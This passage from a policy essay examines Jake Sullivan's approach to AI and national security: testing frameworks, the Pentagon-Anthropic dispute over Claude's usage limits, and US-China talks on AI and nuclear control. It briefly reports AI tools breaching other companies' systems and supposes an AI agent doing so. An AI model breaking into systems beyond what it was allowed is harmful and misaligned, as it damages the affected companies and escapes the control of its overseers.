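The railway comparison is sound as engineering but less helpful as history. Better brakes and signals let trains run faster because a train's safe speed depends on how well it can stop. But American railways spread across the continent while they were still very dangerous to work on. Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, when the country already had more than 160,000 miles of railway, and many companies had put off the change because of the cost. Other safety rules have simply slowed a technology down. A British law of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour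 and required someone to walk ahead of them carrying a red flag.

Sullivan's claim combines two mechanisms that can work separately. Clear rules help officials who don't know what the law allows, and White House officials said they had seen unclear policy discourage experiments. Reliable systems help officials who fear making a serious mistake. Both mechanisms are plausible, but each safeguard also takes time and staff, and by including a waiver clause the administration acknowledged that some safeguards could impede critical operations.

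Adoption did not visibly surge either. Nine months later, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the government was still behind in using AI for national security. Labenz had heard that White House staff were running AI queries on their computers at home and trying to memorise the answers. Sullivan acknowledged the problem and blamed a slow culture, legal issues and the difficulty of working on classified systems. He admitted that he had used the tools much less in office than he did now. Clear rules might fix the legal issues, but making classified systems easier to work on takes money and engineers.

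### From the AI Safety Institute to secret test plans

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day back in office, but the memorandum it had produced remained in place. Sullivan was right to tell Labenz in mid-2025 that the new administration "has not discarded" it, but agencies were not necessarily carrying it out with the same purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its title but keeping voluntary testing among its tasks.

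Testing regained political importance in 2026. In June, Trump issued an executive order on AI security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the order as part of a shift away from leaving technology firms relatively unrestricted. In August, the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced models can hack. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

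Sullivan can claim some vindication, since an administration hostile to Biden's AI policy has returned to the idea of testing models. But the public could see less of the new plan than of Biden's memorandum, which named the dangers and the agency responsible for each. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released its framework.

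### The dispute over Claude

Sullivan said in his 2024 speech that the government was "fully capable" of managing the tension that arises when private companies own the leading technology. In early 2026, that tension became an open conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in January to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused.

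On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Biden's framework was still in force, but it could not settle either point. It left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban such weapons outright. On surveillance, it prohibited tracking people solely for exercising their rights, but a programme that collected data on everybody would not obviously break that rule.

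The framework was also policy, not law, so a president could withdraw its prohibitions. Under a contract for "any lawful use", the Pentagon could then use a model for the previously prohibited purposes unless a statute barred them. Anthropic's terms would have survived a change of policy, which made them valuable as a safeguard but objectionable to the Pentagon. Elected leaders and the commanders under them are supposed to decide how the military fights, and a company that can alter or withhold a model during a war shares in that decision without being accountable to voters.

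The two sides also disagreed about the risks of delay. A Pentagon memorandum quoted in commentary from the University of Oxford said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Sullivan had argued that the military would move slowly if it could not trust its systems, so he would not have accepted that it had to choose between speed and alignment.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so it appears to have been rescinded too. Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy,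 but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Unlike the 2024 waivers, which let agencies set aside safeguards, these exceptions let them keep a supplier they would otherwise have to drop. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the exceptions allowed for the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accused Biden's memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The second charge does not fit the text of Biden's memorandum, which told the procurement working group to help the government gain access to a wide range of AI systems. Trump kept several of Biden's aims, including faster adoption, testing and help for companies against espionage. He also gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI and update the autonomous weapons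 directive. But the public text of the new memorandum lists no prohibited uses beyond censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and has no equivalent of the nuclear rule. A classified annex or later guidance may contain one.

Courts have split over whether the government can label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work. Anthropic asked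 the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected in November that the full court would rehear the case.

In *The Tech High Ground*, published in *Foreign Affairs* during the dispute, Sullivan sided with neither the company nor the Pentagon. He wrote that the debate had shown that norms for military AI "have not caught up with its capabilities", and called for a consensus based on law and values. He conceded that such limits would make it harder to compete in military innovation, because rivals were unlikely to observe them, but thought them essential.

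That concession qualifies his claim, repeated two pages later in the same essay, that safety does not slow a country down. Testing a targeting system can make commanders more willing to use it, but a ban on letting the system choose targets on its own gives up a capability that an opponent may keep. Such a ban has to be justified by what the United States is unwilling to do, even if refusing puts it at some military disadvantage.

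## Talks with China on AI risk and nuclear decisions

A country gives up less by limiting its military AI if its main rival accepts the same limits, and from late 2023 the Biden administration tried to get China to accept such a limit. Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

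Sullivan took part mainly through a channel to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, whom he met in Vienna and Malta in 2023 and in Bangkok and Beijing in 2024. After the Bangkok meeting, both governments said they planned to hold AI talks that spring. Sullivan later told The Cognitive Revolution that he and Wang had matched intense competition with intense diplomacy "to good effect".

Sullivan left the Geneva talks to Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on his National Security Council staff, and Seth Center of the State Department, who together led the American team. It is less clear who drafted the Lima sentence. Sullivan presented it to the press, but he has described the negotiation without saying which parts he handled.

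### Geneva: two accounts of one meeting

Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, which Wang directs. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, so the people who would use military AI seem to have been absent.

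Washington wanted to compare how the two governments handled AI risk and to keep communicating. Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead the writing of global rules and the United States to stop restricting China's AI industry.

The two governments published separate accounts, and each left out the other's complaint. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Its account did not mention chips. The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, reported a stern protest against American "restrictions and pressure" but no accusation of misuse. It also described the Geneva talks as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implied there would be more.

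The first meeting produced no joint statement or agreement, and no second meeting took place before Biden left office. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan concedes that the first meeting yielded no significant results. He still considers it an important step, because it was the first of its kind and the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Neither government's account of the meeting lists those risks, so outsiders can't judge how much the two sides had in common.

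### One sentence in Lima

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan later called this their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. It was an agreed line in accounts of the meeting, not a treaty that either country had to ratify.

Asked by reporters how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and a straightforward principle was a good place.

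A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to endorse similar language at a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

In his essay, published in Australia in January 2026, Sullivan wrote that the sentence had taken over a year to negotiate. The work must therefore have begun around the time of Woodside or earlier. He added that Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so dealing with Washington on this subject would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

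Biden and Xi's wording applies only to a leader's decision about how to respond to a possible attack, which is one step in the process leading to a nuclear launch. Before that decision, satellites and radars detect something, and software and analysts judge whether it is an attack. Afterward, a communications network carries the order.

Much of the danger lies in the steps before the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government could replace Petrov with an AI system and still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a person made the final decision based on the system's report. The American rule of October 2024 also covered steps that inform or carry out a president's decision, and a 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain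 and France was similarly broad. The Lima sentence's narrower wording may have made it easier for China to agree.

The presidents also did not define "control". A leader who has six minutes to approve an attack plan that software has recommended is formally in control, but may have no way to question the recommendation. A leader could also order in peacetime that a system retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership, in which case a human would have made the decision, but long before the attack.

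There is no provision for verification either, and it is hard to imagine one. Neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, and even an inspector who got in would have trouble telling how much the officers relied on software.

Critics can make a good case that the sentence was symbolic. By Sullivan's account, it forbade something nobody was about to do. Xi, who has concentrated power in his own hands, had little reason to give a machine authority over his nuclear weapons. Biden also had only two months left in office, and Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

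The sentence was arguably significant because China had been so unwilling to discuss nuclear issues. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington, after only one meeting, to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later it accepted a nuclear commitment that it had declined to endorse in Seoul and that its partner Russia disliked. The promise is weak, but that matters less than it would in an arms treaty, because a government gains little by secretly breaking a rule that keeps its own leader in charge.

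Both arguments are sound. The sentence probably changed nothing about how either country runs its nuclear forces, but it gave later negotiators wording that Xi had personally approved, which is useful if they try to extend it to early warning.

### How AI differs from nuclear arms control

Sullivan thinks the history of nuclear arms control offers some guidance for AI, because the superpowers limited their weapons even at the height of the Cold War. But his essay lists five ways AI differs from nuclear weapons.

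| Issue | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Missiles and warheads have signatures that others can detect and count | Nobody can count algorithms, or discover everything that one can do |
| Dual use | A fairly clear line separates civilian power from weapons, and an international agency polices it | The same model can advance science and help to kill people |
| Source of danger | Mainly other states | States, terrorists and misaligned systems |
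| Developers | Governments | In the United States, private companies competing with one another |
| Capability | Governments broadly know what a weapon will do | Experts disagree over whether AI is a normal technology or a few years from superintelligence |

The contrast on dual use is slightly overstated, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. That is why governments have argued for decades about Iran's. Verification may be slightly easier than Sullivan suggests, because the largest AI data centres are visible from space and need a lot of electricity. Inspectors could in principle count the chips there, but they would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

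His third difference makes some kinds of cooperation easier. If Washington and Beijing both fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, each has its own reasons to stop its developers from releasing a model that could help, and each can be fairly confident, without inspections, that the other will do the same. The Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* covered shared worries like this in *From Geneva* (2026), in which R. David Edelman drew on seven years of unofficial US–China talks about AI and national security. Sullivan values unofficial talks but thinks they can't replace direct contact between governments.

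The Lima sentence avoided most of these difficulties. It concerned weapons that only governments own, did not depend on what private companies were building, and would hold whether AI levelled off or became superintelligent. The remaining difficulty was verification, which the two presidents left out. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that they could agree on limits to AI models themselves, where all five difficulties would apply.

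Sullivan says that nuclear safeguards took years to design and decades of diplomacy to maintain, and concludes that governments should start on AI immediately. He wants sustained talks at a senior level, but he doesn't propose a second agreement or an order in which to tackle the dangers he lists.

### Managed competition

Sullivan bases the diplomacy on an idea he calls managed competition. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's blueprint was to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". He assumes that neither country will defeat the other, so they will have to live alongside each other indefinitely while competing for the lead in technology, military power and influence. Diplomacy is meant to keep that rivalry from turning into war.

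Sullivan rejects both a new cold war and a policy of changing China's government. He is also sceptical of a grand bargain, a single settlement that would resolve the main disputes between the US and China. He thinks they would keep competing after signing it, because their rivalry is a "chronic condition" that they can manage but not cure. Rivalry would also strain small agreements, but if one collapses the others may survive.

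The record from 2022 to 2024 shows that hard competition and some cooperation can coexist. China attended the Geneva talks 19 months after Washington imposed the chip controls. In Lima, Xi complained about the controls and accepted the sentence on nuclear decisions at the same meeting. Within three weeks, the Commerce Department had tightened the controls again. Sullivan told reporters that he would urge the next administration to keep them.

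This was an easy test, however, because neither country gave up anything it wanted by cooperating. An agreement to delay a powerful model, or to let foreigners inspect a data centre, would be much harder to combine with trying to stay as far ahead as possible.

In the same interview, Labenz pressed Sullivan on whether stability would require both countries to renounce strategic dominance, meaning a position from which one could impose its will on the other. He argued that if each expects the other to seek dominance, they are in an arms race even harder to monitor than the nuclear one. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound "a little evasive". He thought it was too early for declarations and preferred some ambiguity while both countries learned what AI could do.

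Sullivan did offer a few guiding aims: the United States should stay ahead at the frontier, no other country should become so advanced that Americans were helpless against it, and the two governments should keep talking to avoid miscalculation. But China could adopt the second aim for itself, and the further ahead the United States gets, the more reason China has to think it is failing to meet that aim. Ambiguity about dominance may be tolerable when the lead is six months and neither side is helpless, but it would be much harder to sustain if one country were close to a decisive advantage.

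Sullivan's best answer is that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons while still building them. But they reached their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. A country that is behind has less to gain from a limit, unless the limit restricts the leader more.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Official talks on AI resumed only under Trump. In 2025 China focused on a wider audience, and in July its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that July that the governments had announced few details. He noted that both governments had become more worried since April, when Anthropic released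 its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cyberattacks.

Chow also quoted Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, who argued that talks would show Washington what China was doing with AI and where it was vulnerable. That gives American hawks a reason to support the talks, but also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little in them.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and technology specialists had met specifically to discuss AI risk. Trade negotiators meet often and have the attention of both presidents. But they also bargain over tariffs and technology restrictions, so either side could use the safety talks as leverage, and a trade dispute could halt them.

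Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The two governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with another exchange due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

As in 2024, the two accounts differed. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said the leaders had agreed on that name. The Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which presents both statements. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that two days later a Chinese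 spokesman repeated Beijing's position from Geneva that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

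The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but a week after Bessent's speech its basic rules were still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for sending an alert matters because a government would reveal its weaknesses by reporting every malfunction, but would give no useful warning if it waited for a disaster. Sullivan's point about private developers also applies, since Washington can't warn Beijing about an AI agent that has broken into other companies' systems until the developer notices and tells the government.

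Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. As of early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue had met as a separate session.

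AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Xi's government shares that understanding, it is much broader than the Lima statement, because it would also cover conventional weapons and perhaps early warning. It may also be weaker, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Bessent's account at least suggests that the principle Sullivan presented in 2024 survived the change of president.

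The most prominent document from Shenzhen, a declaration by Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Its four points are reforming the United Nations, supplying more refined fuel, restraining international courts and reducing nuclear risks. The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risk and proliferation. They did not repeat the Lima sentence, although the declaration would have been a good place for it because Putin signed it and Russia had earlier opposed similar wording.

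The nuclear pledge dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made it, as Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. All three countries repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a three-way dialogue is more substantial, if the dialogue happens.

Sullivan was dismissive of the Shenzhen summit. "Were there any practical results? No," he told CNN on 22 November, according to IANS's *Former NSA Sullivan says Shenzhen summit delivered no practical gains for US* (2026). He thought the summit suggested that Washington was drawing closer to authoritarian leaders than to its democratic allies. Yet he had defended the Geneva talks, which also lacked practical results, because the two sides had at least begun to talk. By that standard the promised nuclear dialogue deserves some credit, and he acknowledged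 "some logic" in getting China to the table. His stronger objection is to Putin's presence and the message the summit sent, since Putin had not been at Geneva and Ukraine had not been at stake there.

Sullivan told CNN that in 2022 he proposed nuclear talks on avoiding unintended escalation to a senior Chinese foreign-affairs official, who "basically said to me, no". He believes Beijing wanted to expand its arsenal before negotiating. By his figures, China has gone from fewer than 300 warheads to about 600 and is heading towards 1,000 or even 1,500, which would bring it closer to parity with the United States and Russia.

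The same reasoning would make China wary of limits on AI. In October 2026 Sullivan thought Beijing was not ready to agree to a joint slowdown in frontier AI development. If both countries had stopped that month, the United States would have kept its lead, which he estimated at about six months. China would have more reason to agree if it had caught up, or if it came to believe that the next models would be dangerous no matter who built them first.
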